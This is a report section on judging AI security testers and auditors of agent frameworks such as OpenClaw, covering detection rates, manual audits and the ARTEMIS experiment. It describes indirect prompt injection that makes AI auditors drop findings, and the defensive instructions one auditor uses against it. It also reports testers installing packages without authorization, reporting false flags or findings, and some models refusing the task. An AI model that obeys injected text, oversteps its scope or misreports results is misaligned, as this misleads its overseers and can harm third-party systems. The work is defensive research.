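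Different language-model auditors probably find many of the same flaws, because they learn from much of the same public code and many of the same published advisories. For two general-purpose auditors, the estimate of total flaws is therefore best treated as a likely minimum. An estimate well above the number of flaws already found gives the team good reason to keep looking, while one close to that number may mean they have found most of the easy ones.

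### What a clean report shows

When a tool reports no serious flaw in a framework, the chance that there is one anyway depends on the tool's recall and on how likely a flaw was before the test.

If 50 out of 100 frameworks had one serious flaw each, a tool with 60% recall would find 30 of the flaws and miss 20. If it raised no false alarms, the other 50 frameworks would also get clean reports, so 20 of the 70 clean reports, or 29%, would be for frameworks with a serious flaw. A clean report would therefore lower the chance of a serious flaw from 50% to 29%, which is useful but far from showing that the software is safe.

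The 50% and 60% figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured either for a typical agent framework. The next table shows how much they matter.

| Chance of a serious flaw before the test | After a clean report at 20% recall | At 60% recall | At 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| 50% | 44% | 29% | 9% |
| 90% | 88% | 78% | 47% |

The 20% column is close to what Semgrep Pro achieved on OpenClaw's known flaws, and a clean report at that level barely lowers the chance of a serious flaw. The bottom row best fits a large, young project that publishes new advisories every week. In that row, the chance of a serious flaw is still almost one half after a clean report from an excellent tool.

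The calculation assumes that each flawed framework has exactly one flaw. A framework with several flaws is less likely to get a clean report. If a program had 20 flaws and a tool found each with a probability of 21.7%, independently of the others, it would miss all of them less than 1% of the time. A clean report on a program like OpenClaw is therefore more likely to mean that the scan failed or examined the wrong files than that the program has no flaws.

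The result also depends on which recall is used. Semgrep Pro's average was about 22%, but it detected none of the 15 flaws that involve following a link out of a folder. By the exact form of the rule of three, its true recall for that class could still be as high as 18%. Even at 18%, a clean report would lower a 50% chance of such a flaw only to 45%. For a class, component or setting that the tool didn't cover, recall is zero and a clean report doesn't change the chance.

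Running the same tool again helps less than it seems to. If two runs were independent, a second clean report would lower the chance of a flaw from 29% to 14%. But a tool that lacks the rule or knowledge to recognize a flaw will miss it every time, in which case the chance stays at 29%. A second tool that works differently is more informative because it is less likely to miss the same flaws, which also makes it a better second catch.

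Some of the worst flaws in widely used software went undetected through many assessments. Lbath and colleagues examined public records in which the age of the faulty code is known, including those for the Linux kernel and Windows. Each month from July to October 2026, severe flaws at least ten years old were reported 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. Specialists and automated tools had examined much of that code for years. The records show no sign so far that old flaws are running out.

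## Can the system under test mislead the tester?

An AI tester learns about its target by reading text that other people wrote. A code auditor reads comments and documentation, a tester of MCP servers reads tool descriptions, and a tester attacking a live installation reads web pages and error messages. Any of this text may contain instructions addressed to the tester. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) calls this indirect prompt injection and explains that it can change which tool a model selects, what arguments it supplies and how it interprets earlier results.

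A misled tester may leave a real flaw out of its report, add a false one, or act outside the scope that the system's owner agreed to. Acting outside the scope can damage somebody else's system.

The risk depends on who wrote the text. OpenClaw's maintainers have no reason to sabotage an audit they want, but the author of a malicious skill has one, because a clean report helps the skill spread. A project with honest maintainers can also contain hostile text from a dishonest contributor or a compromised library.

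### Comments that hide a flaw

Static misleading comments seem to have little effect on code review by LLMs. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short programs with one flaw each and gave them to eight models with different sets of comments. Some comments were accurate, and others falsely presented the code as safe. Over 9,366 evaluations, the misleading comments changed the models' detection rates by −5% to +4%, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The choice of model mattered much more. Without any comments, the commercial models detected 89–96% of the flaws and the open ones 53–72%.

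Thornton didn't test attackers who revise their comments after seeing how a model responds. *ALIBI* (2026) did, and found that comments adapted to a detector consistently suppressed reports the detector otherwise made correctly. Adaptive attacks on prompt-injection defences show a similar pattern, so a test with fixed comments provides little evidence of how a model would handle a determined attacker.

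The amount of misleading text can matter too. SecurityBrief Asia's *Cloudflare warns of AI code review prompt injection* (2026) describes a Cloudflare study of 100 malicious or abusive scripts. The share of a script made up of deceptive comments mattered more than how forcefully the comments tried to steer the model. Those scripts were harmful by design, so the study is more relevant to scanning agent skills than to finding mistakes in a framework written in good faith.

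Removing all comments before the review, an obvious defence, made the weaker models less accurate in Thornton's tests because they lost helpful context. Giving the model a conventional analyser's findings to check worked best. Detection reached 96.9%, and the models caught 47% of the flaws they had previously missed. This result is probably too favourable, since Thornton had confirmed that conventional analysers could detect every flaw in the set. General-purpose analysers detected less than a quarter of the flaws in OpenClaw's later advisories, so they would have given a model far fewer useful hints.

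### Which testers are exposed?

In September, Rahul Dev T Y and Nath (2026) surveyed the threats to 20 AI penetration testers in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*. They divided attacks into six classes, of which three target the language model at different stages of its lifecycle and three target the parts that turn a model into an agent. They rated each tester's exposure to each class as high, medium or low. The last column counts the high ratings.

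| Class of attack | What the attacker manipulates | Testers with high exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The text from which the model first learns | 2 of 20 |
| Fine-tuning and alignment | The later training that shapes its behaviour | 2 of 20 |
| Inference-time | What the model reads during a test | 15 of 20 |
| Memory and knowledge | Stored notes and reference material | 8 of 20 |
| Coordination | Messages between cooperating agents | 10 of 11 |
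| Tools and execution | Tools, plugins and the commands the agent runs | 13 of 20 |

Only 11 of the testers use several agents, so the coordination class doesn't apply to the other nine.

Rahul Dev T Y and Nath place these attacks at three trust boundaries. The model boundary separates the language model from the agent built on it. The context boundary separates trusted instructions from material that arrives during the test, and the execution boundary separates the model's text from real actions. They consider the most realistic threat to deployed testers to be attacks through the material a tester reads, because the target is an untrusted source of information.

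The survey found no tester that adequately checked what a command would do before running it. Such a check is difficult because authorized and unauthorized commands can look almost identical. For example, the same port scan may be permitted at one address and illegal at the next. None of the 11 multi-agent testers verified that messages between agents were trustworthy or that stored knowledge was intact. All 20 testers also relied on the model's provider to protect the training process, and the testers' developers can't verify that protection themselves.

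Rahul Dev T Y and Nath based these ratings on published designs and didn't attack any of the testers. A "high" rating means that a design is directly exposed and its paper describes no mitigation. A tester may have protections that its paper doesn't mention, or protections that fail in practice. The ratings are also rough in places. One table lists PentestGPT as having no persistent memory, while another marks its memory as unverified.

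### How AI-Infra-Guard protects its auditor

AI-Infra-Guard's auditor for MCP servers has two layers of defence. The first is a set of instructions that require the model to treat files and tool responses as data, never to follow directions in them, and never to drop a finding or end the audit because a file contains an instruction to do so. They also warn the model about encoded or invisible text.

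The second layer is in the surrounding program. It adds everything the auditor reads to the conversation as data for analysis, so a hostile file can't create a new task or mark the audit as complete by itself. This layer also restricts the file-reading tool to the repository.

The program's guarantees are more reliable than the instructions, but they cover less. A file can't end the audit directly, but it might lead the model to call the tool that ends it. The limit on paths protects other files on the auditor's machine, but not the accuracy of the report. Yang and colleagues describe that limit only for the file-reading tool. The auditor also has a shell, which could reach other files unless something else restricts it.

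The skill scanner has stricter limits. It never runs the skill it examines, can use only approved tools, and can read only files in the skill's folder. It also limits file sizes and cuts off very long outputs.

Yang and colleagues tested the skill scanner with nine models on 5,520 cases drawn from 62,652 published skills. Some harmful skills contain hidden instructions, so the scanner's high recall suggests that such text doesn't usually defeat it. But the published scores don't separate skills that target the scanner from those that target the user's agent, and they don't compare the scanner with its defences on and off. The scores also don't apply to the MCP auditor. Yang and colleagues explain that auditor's defences but give no success rate for attacks on them.

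A direct test would plant hostile text in repositories with known flaws, run the auditor with and without each defence, and count the flaws that disappear from the report. The attacker would need to adapt to the auditor, because in an earlier experiment an adaptive attacker eventually defeated every defence that relied on the model to protect itself.

### Limiting what a misled tester can do

Other precautions limit the harm if these defences fail, and each protects something different.

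| Precaution | What it protects | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation in a disposable machine or container | The tester's own computer and other clients' files | Damage to the target |
| Limited credentials | Accounts and data that the test doesn't need | Misuse of the access that the tester does have |
| Scope enforcement outside the model | Systems that the owner didn't agree to test | Destructive commands on a permitted target |
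| Logs | The ability to reconstruct what happened | The harm itself |

None of the four stops the tester from omitting a flaw, because an omission requires no forbidden action. Logs can help a reviewer notice an omission if they show that the tester dropped a promising lead or never opened a file. A second tool that doesn't read comments is also useful.

Keeping a test in scope is harder when the target is also an agent. Suppose a tester persuades a test copy of OpenClaw to open a web page. The request comes from OpenClaw's machine, so a firewall around the tester won't block it. The network rules have to cover the target as well.

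Testers can exceed their instructions even when nobody attacks them. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), Peng, Li and colleagues ran 13 open-source penetration testers and reviewed their logs. VulnBot and PentestGPT had installed third-party packages without authorization, which makes a test harder to reproduce and could introduce malicious code. Peng and colleagues recommend running testers with as few privileges as possible, allowing only listed commands, and adding a mechanism that stops dangerous operations.

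The study also shows that logs are hard to review. One session can produce tens or hundreds of thousands of lines, and more than 15 researchers spent four months reviewing about 1,500 logs. Language models summarized short passages well but couldn't reliably find the important decisions in very long logs. A short, separate list of every address contacted and every command run would be easier to check against the agreed scope.

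Some systems check the log while the test is running. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes one that compares each recorded action with EU law on AI and data protection, then adds corrections to the agent's next prompt. This can catch a problem earlier than a review after the test. But the corrections are also text, and the model may not follow them.

### Errors that need no attacker

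A tester can also report a success that never happened. Peng and colleagues gave the 13 specialized testers and two general-purpose coding agents 22 of the XBOW web challenges, where the goal is to find a hidden flag. Each system tried each challenge twice, normally with the model DeepSeek V3.2. The detailed results list false flags for 28 of the 286 combinations of specialized tester and challenge, or about 10%. CHYing reported false flags on nine of the 22 challenges. The paper's summary says that eight of the 13 testers made this mistake, but the detailed results name only six.

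Most of the false flags were misreadings of real text. On one challenge, three testers decoded a string on the home page and assumed it was the flag. Another tester sent a test value to the application, received it back and mistook it for the flag. In other cases, the surrounding program searched the model's output for anything shaped like a flag and submitted a placeholder that the model had never presented as the answer.

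False flags also appeared with stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, both since superseded. A benchmark's checker can reject a wrong flag, but a tester that makes this mistake in a real assessment may report a false finding and stop looking for real ones. A check outside the model, such as a planted marker, would catch many of these errors.

Testers also overlook useful information. One challenge used an old version of the Apache web server with a publicly known flaw. In 5 of 30 runs, the tester found the exact version number but didn't connect it with the flaw and tried other attacks. In another 17, it identified the flaw but couldn't fully exploit it. The logs don't show whether the tester overlooked the version in those five runs because the conversation had grown too long or because the model didn't recognize its importance.

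In another run, a single tool response exceeded the model's length limit and crashed the session. Summarizing older messages can't prevent this, because the response is too large on its own. The program has to shorten the response before passing it to the model, which may remove evidence the tester needs.

Written records seem to help with longer attacks. One challenge required the tester to combine two flaws, and only 5 of 30 runs succeeded. Peng and colleagues attribute two of the successes to testers that kept notes on what they found and passed them to later steps. But three simpler testers without notes solved the challenge reliably when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced DeepSeek V3.2, so better models may reduce the need for notes.

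### Criminal use of Cairn

A tester can work as its developers intended and still do harm if the person running it has no permission to test the target. Cairn is an open-source penetration-testing tool that coordinates several AI agents, and its user supplies a target and a goal in ordinary language. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, October 2026) reports that at least three groups of attackers used it for financial theft and to gain lasting access to systems. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, November 2026) describes Chinese-speaking attackers who obtained access or data at 10 of at least 19 targeted organizations. The two reports may cover some of the same victims, so their totals shouldn't be added.

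*Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) describes an attack on universities in East Asia in which the operator set the goal and Cairn's agents chose the steps. One attempt failed after 148 actions over 16 hours, and another after more than six hours. But a failed attempt takes little of the operator's attention, and the same attack may have uncovered a previously unknown flaw. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) reports that widely available AI tools were helping attackers breach corporate networks within hours.

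An authorized test and a criminal attack can involve the same software, target and goal. The difference is the owner's permission, which the software can't easily verify. Cairn's developers could require proof of permission, but anyone could remove that check from an open-source program. Scope limits protect clients from an honest tester's mistakes, but they don't restrain a criminal who controls the settings. Keeping such tools private would also hurt the many small and medium-sized organizations that, as Peng and colleagues point out, lack the resources for security testing.

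*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* describes research in which defenders plant misleading content on their own systems to divert an attacker's agent. Such content could mislead a tester the owner has hired in the same way, so the owner would need to disclose it or remove it from the test copy.

The Cairn cases also show that a tester's records need protection. In *Inside Cairn*, Snorre (2026) found more than 20 Cairn control panels open to the internet that were probably in malicious use. The panels exposed the attackers' targets and methods in detail, along with victims' secrets. Many apparently legitimate security teams had exposed their operations in the same way, potentially putting their clients at risk.

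## How should automated findings be weighed against a manual audit?

People and AI tools have rarely tested the same system under the same rules. The main exception is an experiment on a university's computer science network, which Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) describe in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*.

### Ten professionals and an AI team on one network

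The network had about 8,000 machines. Lin and colleagues paid ten professional penetration testers $2,000 each, gave them accounts with a student's permissions and asked them to work for at least ten hours. They also ran several existing AI agents and one of their own, ARTEMIS, from the same kind of virtual machine. In ARTEMIS, a supervisor agent keeps a list of tasks and starts sub-agents to do them. A separate module discards duplicates and tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

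Each valid flaw earned a score:

- D + E + W if the tester exploited it
- D − 0.2E + W if the tester only showed that the conditions for it were present

D is the difficulty of detecting a flaw, E is the difficulty of exploiting it, and W is its severity weight, from 1 (informational) to 8 (critical). One critical flaw in the department's name servers had D = 2 and E = 8, so it was worth 18 points with a working exploit and 8.4 without one. Invalid reports earned no points and carried no penalty.

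| Tester | Submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, an older research agent, with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. It was also in the top three for severity points, difficulty points and number of valid findings, so its high rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. But it led the next professional by only 5.2 points, less than the severity weight of one critical flaw, and Lin and colleagues report only one run of each version.

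The professionals were much more accurate than ARTEMIS. Of their 71 submissions, 69 were valid, one was a duplicate and one was wrong. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22 findings between them: 15 were valid, one was a duplicate and six were wrong. In one case, ARTEMIS wrongly reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server had returned a success code. The server had sent it back to the login page, which someone using a browser would have noticed at once.

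The tools that the professionals and ARTEMIS used also affected what they found. Eight of the ten professionals found they could take control of a Windows machine through a remote console in the browser. ARTEMIS, which worked from a command line, reported two minor configuration mistakes in the same console and moved on. But the command line helped it on an old server whose page wouldn't load in modern browsers because its encryption was outdated. The professionals gave up on that server, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in.

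Lin and colleagues then chose four flaws that people had found but ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying detail. With these hints, it found each flaw at least once, which suggests that its main difficulty was recognizing where to look, not carrying out the attack. People also failed to follow up leads. One of the strongest professionals noted a promising directory server but never returned to it, whereas ARTEMIS could start a sub-agent for each lead and had up to eight working at once.

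The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour and came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, nearly the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. Tarre (2026), in *Secure.com flags 21 flaws in AI pentest on live stacks*, reports that the security company Secure.com described ARTEMIS as placing second at around $18 an hour, which combines one version's rank with the other's cost. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the time of the researcher who watched each AI session and could stop it.

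The test lasted ten hours, whereas most penetration tests take one to two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about it and let through actions they would normally have blocked. Newer models have since replaced all the ones in the study. Lin and colleagues expected that better control of graphical interfaces would remove many of the weaknesses they saw, so the gap in accuracy may be smaller now.

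Claude Code and MAPTA found nothing because their models refused the task. A summary that listed only the number of findings would make it look as if they had tested the software and found no vulnerabilities.

### Several methods on one program

Older studies examined whether different methods find the same flaws. In 2011 and 2013, Austin and colleagues applied manual and automated methods to three medical records programs. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with almost four million lines of code.

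The study compared four methods. In planned manual testing, testers write test cases from a security standard and run them. In exploratory testing, they look for flaws using their own judgement. Automated scanners attack the running program, and static analysers search its code for risky patterns.

| Method | Distinct flaws | Found by no other method | More severe flaws | Flaws per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
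| Planned manual testing | 37 | 11 | 32 | 0.69 |
| Exploratory manual testing | 185 | 157 | 165 | 2.22 |
| Automated scanners | 23 | 13 | 17 | 0.55 |
| Static analysers | 823 | 822 | 142 | 1.17 |

The four methods found 1,033 distinct flaws, of which 1,003 (97%) were found by only one method. Static analysis found the most, but exploratory testing found more of the severe ones, including 119 of the 150 severe injection flaws. Planned testing found few flaws but covered the widest range of types. Dropping any of the four methods would have left some flaws undiscovered.

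The exploratory result came from 62 students, who found about three flaws each, so a single auditor wouldn't have matched it. The hourly rates came from separate student exercises. In the earlier studies, the automated tools were much faster than people, and on one program the scanner found 71 flaws an hour. But Elder and colleagues suspect that Austin and colleagues counted each correct alert as a flaw. In OpenMRS, 787 correct scanner alerts pointed to 23 distinct flaws, so counting alerts instead of flaws can make a tool look more than 30 times as productive.

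AI reviewers have changed which flaws automated methods can find, but each method still misses flaws that another catches. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) compared Snyk Code, a commercial static analyser, with several AI reviewers on 20 open-source web applications containing 108 known flaws. In one pairing, Snyk Code found 16 flaws that the AI reviewer missed, most of which involved only one file each, while the reviewer found 12 that Snyk Code missed, including authorization flaws and seven that involved several files. Together, they found as much as all the comparable configurations combined. The benchmark carries Snyk's name, so it may favour the kinds of flaw that Snyk's analyser looks for.

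Claude Code's security review missed some flaws by policy. It excludes one class of denial-of-service flaw and reports certain others only when its confidence is extremely high. A team can't tell from an empty report whether the review looked for a flaw and found none or was instructed to ignore it.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 265 code changes that had each introduced a flaw. GPT-5.6 with OpenAI's Codex Security tool found 126 of the flaws (47.5%) and returned an empty report for 72 of the changes. Together, the agents found 242 (91.3%), but a team that ran them all would also have to sort through all their false alarms. Codex Security produced only a quarter fewer findings on the repaired code, so most of its findings either concerned something else or persisted after the flaw was fixed.

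None of these 2026 comparisons included human auditors, and the earlier ones didn't include language models. Both sets support using several methods on the same code, but none measured how much a human auditor adds to a current AI reviewer.

### IBM's tests of two agent products

In 2025, a team at IBM tested two proprietary agent products and had access to the products' developers. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* how they chose what to attack and why the products' defences failed.

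One product was an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub and proposes fixes. The testers began with a threat model, which describes who might attack and what they would want. They considered an outsider who can open a bug report but not change code, and a repository owner who can do both. Either might try to damage someone else's project, steal private code or take over the computers that run the assistant.

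They then found weaknesses that an outsider could combine:

| Layer | What the developers relied on | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A repository owner reads the report before starting the assistant | The report could contain text that the owner's page didn't display but the model read |
| Model | The assistant checks the report against the code | It often believed the report when the two disagreed |
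| Commands | A list of permitted commands | Some permitted programs could start others |
| Container | Existing cloud security | The container could reach outside servers and storage holding copies of other repositories |
| Monitoring | Alerts for unusual activity | The assistant's actions came from a trusted internal service, so they raised no alarm |

The flaw in the command list resembles those in OpenClaw's allowlist, but its effect was more serious because the container gave little protection. A tester who examined only the command filter would not have learned that a bug report in one project could expose code from another.

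Eykholt and colleagues learned about some of these assumptions by asking the developers what protections they had in place. The developers replied that an owner who tagged a report consented to anything the agent did. They also relied on the cloud environment because it had hosted ordinary applications safely. Their trust in that environment explains several of the missing safeguards, but an auditor could read all the code without discovering it.

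The other product let customers build chatbots with their own tools. Customers could already build a malicious chatbot, so the testers excluded that from the scope and asked whether a chatbot's code could reach anything outside its own environment. The code could run system commands in a poorly isolated container. A debugging feature ran customers' code without involving the model, so the model's refusals gave no protection. Files also remained in storage between sessions, which could have exposed one customer's data to another.

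This is good evidence that people can connect flaws across layers, but no AI tool tested the same products, so it doesn't show that a tool would have missed these flaws. Eykholt and colleagues also don't report the hours they spent or a full count of findings, so readers can't compare their productivity with that of an automated assessment.

A design review of OpenClaw's February 2026 code found that permissions apply at several levels, with complicated rules about which takes precedence. An owner can therefore write a valid policy that permits more than they meant to. OpenClaw's audit command can check settings against a list of dangerous values, but detecting this kind of mistake requires knowing what the owner intended, which a manual auditor can find out by asking.

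### What published manual audits cover

Published audits of open-source AI software vary widely in scope, so their counts of findings are hard to compare. The table includes an audit of OpenVPN, an established program for encrypted connections, to show the difference in effort.

| Audit | Effort | Scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradio, 2024 | 4 weeks | A library for building web interfaces to models | 27 issues, 8 High |
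| ExecuTorch, 2026 | During January and February | Selected parts of a program for running models on phones and other devices | 42 issues, 8 High |
| 25 AI projects, from late 2024 | 4 hours of code review each | The most obvious serious flaws | 10 flaws specific to AI |
| Nine agent frameworks | One person for about a month | Mainly missing checks | 18 reports, 6 accepted so far |
| OpenVPN 2.7 | 16 weeks | A release candidate | 18 issues, 1 Critical |

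The Gradio figures come from Trail of Bits' *Hugging Face Gradio* (2024). OSTIF, a nonprofit that arranges audits of open-source software, published the ExecuTorch figures. SRLabs, a security consultancy, audited OpenVPN and found about one issue a week, compared with seven a week for Gradio. OpenVPN is a mature program and probably had fewer easy flaws left, so the lower rate doesn't mean its auditors were less capable.

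The ExecuTorch auditors concentrated on how the program reads model files and manages memory, and most of their findings concerned unchecked input. They recommended a review of the complete component. The 42 issues are therefore evidence about the parts they examined, and finding few flaws of other types does not show that those types are rare.

Korczynski and Korczynski, of the security company Ada Logics, examined 25 projects, including LangChain, LlamaIndex and AutoGPT. They looked at each project's users and exposed interfaces before reading its code. In one application for asking questions about documents, they showed that a hostile file could make the model ignore the other files or give harmful health advice. They couldn't point to a faulty line of code, and found the problem by considering that people would use the application with untrusted files.

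Four hours is very little time for a large framework, as the paper acknowledges. It also reports that 12 of the 25 projects had no published CVEs from the previous two years, and that none of the 12 showed signs of earlier security work. Their clean records probably reflect a lack of testing.

Lusk, working alone, audited the nine agent frameworks and reports the results in *What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks*. The post is dated April 2025 but must be from 2026, because it calls OpenClaw by a name the project adopted in January 2026. Lusk looked for each security check at every point where the same data could enter. The most common problem was that a visual editor enforced a limit but the program underneath accepted requests that broke it. Lusk reproduced every finding at least three times. Of the eight reports with a clear decision, maintainers accepted six and closed two as disputed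 or intended.

Lusk found no flaws in CrewAI or IronClaw, an agent similar to OpenClaw but written in Rust. Lusk credits Rust for IronClaw's result. This is plausible for some flaws, but Lusk audited nine frameworks in a month, with only a few days for each, and could have missed others. The clean result for CrewAI also doesn't cover its behaviour in conversation, where it resisted fewer attacks than AutoGen in Nguyen and Husain's tests.

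### The limits of a manual audit

An audit can improve a project in ways that a list of flaws doesn't show. According to Trail of Bits' *Auditing Gradio 5, Hugging Face's ML GUI framework* (2024), Gradio's developers used the findings to strengthen its default settings for local, hosted and shared applications. Some flaws still remained after the audit.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-63* (2026) describes a flaw involving the server's own access token in every Gradio release from 4.16.0 until 6.6.0. That range includes version 5, for which Trail of Bits did the audit. The auditors may have missed the flaw, or the login component may have been outside their scope. Either way, a user who treated the audit as proof of safety would have been wrong for more than a year.

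Auditors also work to a deadline, so they may not find all the bugs that a deeper design problem causes, as Trail of Bits notes. An audit report describes one version of the code, but the project keeps changing. OpenClaw published 247 advisories in the six weeks to mid-April 2026, so even a thorough audit from February would soon have been out of date. A cheap automated assessment can run again on every release.

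Different auditors find different flaws. The ten professionals in the ARTEMIS experiment found 49 distinct flaws between them, most of which were each found by only one or two people. The most productive testers submitted 13 each, about a quarter of the total. The short test and large network partly explain this, but a client who hires one tester for ten hours could expect similar gaps.

Many audits called manual now use AI heavily. Guido (2026), in *How we made Trail of Bits AI-Native (so far)*, reports that Trail of Bits auditors went from finding 15 bugs a week to 200 on some engagements. These were selected engagements, and a bug isn't necessarily a security flaw. For an audit of Miden, a system for producing cryptographic proofs, Trail of Bits used agents to build custom tools and formal models before the code review began. The audit of OpenClaw also combined OpenAI's Codex with human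 review.

Supposedly automated assessments also often rely on people to choose the targets and check the results. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* describes an AI-assisted system that quickly found real flaws in several cryptographic programs but missed some that the company's staff found later. It is therefore more useful to know how much of each step people did than whether an assessment was labelled "manual" or "autonomous".

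### How much to believe a finding

A finding that an independent party has reproduced is valid whether an automated tool or a human auditor reported it. Confidence in an unreproduced finding should depend on how often its source's findings on similar code have proved correct. An assessment that finds no flaws is evidence only about the code, settings and types of flaw it covered.

Findings should be reproduced independently of the tester. ARTEMIS had a module for reproducing its findings, yet six of its 22 submissions were wrong. A planted marker, a fixed test or a person who checks the effect directly can catch mistakes that another part of the same system repeats. Reproducing an effect doesn't show that it crosses a boundary in the project's trust model or matters in real deployments.

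Suppose a tool reports 100 flaws, of which 12 are real. ClawAudit's rules achieved this precision in a small sample. A reviewer examines each report without trying an exploit. Assume, for illustration, that the reviewer accepts 90% of the real flaws and 10% of the false ones. On average, the reviewer will accept 10.8 real flaws and 8.8 false ones, so an accepted but unreproduced finding has about a 55% chance of being real (10.8 / 19.6).

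In general, if a source's precision is p and the reviewer accepts a share s of its real flaws and a share f of its false ones, the probability that an accepted finding is real is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). The next table shows this probability for the same imaginary reviewer and sources with different precision.

| Source's precision | If the reviewer accepts the finding | If the reviewer rejects it |
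|---|---|---|
| 12%, as for ClawAudit's rules | 55% | 1.5% |
| 42%, as for all the reports that OpenClaw's maintainers decided on | 87% | 7% |
| 90%, as for the best AI systems of late 2026 | 99% | 50% |

A project shouldn't treat every source of findings alike. In the bottom row, a flaw that a highly accurate system reports and this reviewer rejects is still as likely to be real as not, so it makes sense to test it on a running copy. In the top row, the maintainers can safely close almost everything the reviewer rejects.

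For the tool with 12% precision, accepting fewer false findings helps far more than missing fewer real flaws. If the reviewer accepted every real flaw, the share of accepted findings that are real would rise only from 55% to 58%, but it would rise to 86% if the reviewer instead accepted 2% of false findings rather than 10%. A well-designed exploit test is persuasive because a false finding will almost never pass it.

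A second reviewer with the same error rates would raise the 55% to 92% if the two made their mistakes independently. Independent mistakes are less likely with two sessions of the same model than with a model and a test on a live copy.

The calculation needs a relevant figure for precision, which can vary widely between projects. In the studies by Austin and colleagues, static analysis had a precision of 26% on one medical records program, 8% on another and 2% on the third. A company's success rate on web applications may therefore be a poor guide to the accuracy of its reports on an agent framework. The source's record on the same project and type of flaw is a better guide, if one exists.

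Manual findings need the same scrutiny as automated ones. The professionals in the ARTEMIS experiment were almost always right, but none of the eight critical flaws that Khalid claimed to have found in Clawdbot was exploitable as described. The fact that a person wrote a report is a reason to expect few false positives only if that person has a good record.

#### When the two assessments disagree

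Suppose the tool's finding has a 55% probability of being real, but a manual audit of the same code didn't mention it. If the auditors would have found 60% of such flaws (also an illustrative figure), their failure to report this one lowers the probability to 33%. This is a reason to give the finding a lower priority but not to dismiss it.

The manual audit should often count for even less. In OpenMRS, the other three methods found only one of the 823 flaws that static analysis reported. If manual testers rarely find the kind of flaw a static analyser reports, their failure to report it is almost no evidence against the finding, and the probability that the flaw is real stays close to 55%.

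Likewise, an AI tool's clean report has no bearing on a flaw that people found outside the tool's coverage.

### What a report should state

Readers can weigh a finding or a clean result only if the report explains how the testers obtained it. These details matter for human audits as well:

| Detail | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Commit or release | The flaw may be new or already repaired. A version number alone can be ambiguous if the project changes a release after publishing it |
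| Configuration | The sandbox, approvals, network access and installed tools can decide whether an attack works |
| Trust model | The same behaviour can be a flaw between strangers and intended between an owner and their agent |
| AI model and surrounding program | With one review program, Claude Opus 5 found 14 flaws that Sonnet 5 missed, and Sonnet 5 found 2 that Opus 5 missed |
| Budget | An assessment that stopped after ten minutes is weaker evidence than one that ran for 16 hours |
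| Number of runs | A flaw that a tool finds in one run out of five will usually be absent from a single report |
| Validation | Readers need to know who reproduced the finding, how, and what effect they observed |

For AI models, the report should also give the settings and instructions, including any types of flaw the tester was told to ignore. It should describe the program around the model in as much detail as the model itself, since GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent on the same university network.

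A budget should include human time as well as model fees. If three experts spent a week discarding false alarms, the remaining findings are the work of both the experts and the AI. The report should say how many candidates they started with and how many they rejected. A manual audit report should similarly give the number of auditors, their hours, the tools they used and the components they didn't reach.

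The objections OpenClaw's founder raised to the *Agents of Chaos* study show why leaving out the configuration is a problem. If the headlines had included the configuration, readers could have judged whether the failures applied to their installations.

Some details may be too sensitive to publish before the maintainers have fixed the flaw. The testers can still give the maintainers a full account and publish the version, settings and validation method later.

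### Where human hours add most

Checking every finding from an imprecise tool is a poor use of an expert's time. An expert who spent two hours on each finding, the low end of Robinson's estimate, would need 200 hours to check 100 findings at 12% precision and would confirm 12 flaws. If the imaginary reviewer filtered the findings first, experts would check about 20 in 39 hours and confirm almost 11 flaws. The filter would reject about one real flaw, so a team might still check a sample of the rejected findings, especially for severe types of flaw.

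Experts are more useful before the scan, when somebody has to decide what the system should prevent. A tool can show that one user can read another's conversation, but people have to say whether those users trust each other. IBM's testers made a similar decision when they excluded malicious chatbots from their scope. If developers write these decisions down, later automated assessments can use them.

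Manual auditors can also look for assumptions that aren't visible in any single component. They can ask who approves an action, what that person sees, which system runs the command and what else that system can reach. Long-running agents can increasingly investigate these questions themselves, but they still need someone to supply facts that aren't in the code, such as which accounts different teams share.

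Attacks specific to agents deserve planned manual testing. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP02 Conduct context-aware penetration testing with multi-agent attack simulation* recommends Amazon's own AI testing service but advises customers to add some scenarios by hand, including hostile instructions that pass from one agent to another, false information in an agent's memory, and ways to bypass human approval. The advice to add scenarios by hand is more credible because Amazon has a commercial interest in presenting its service as complete.

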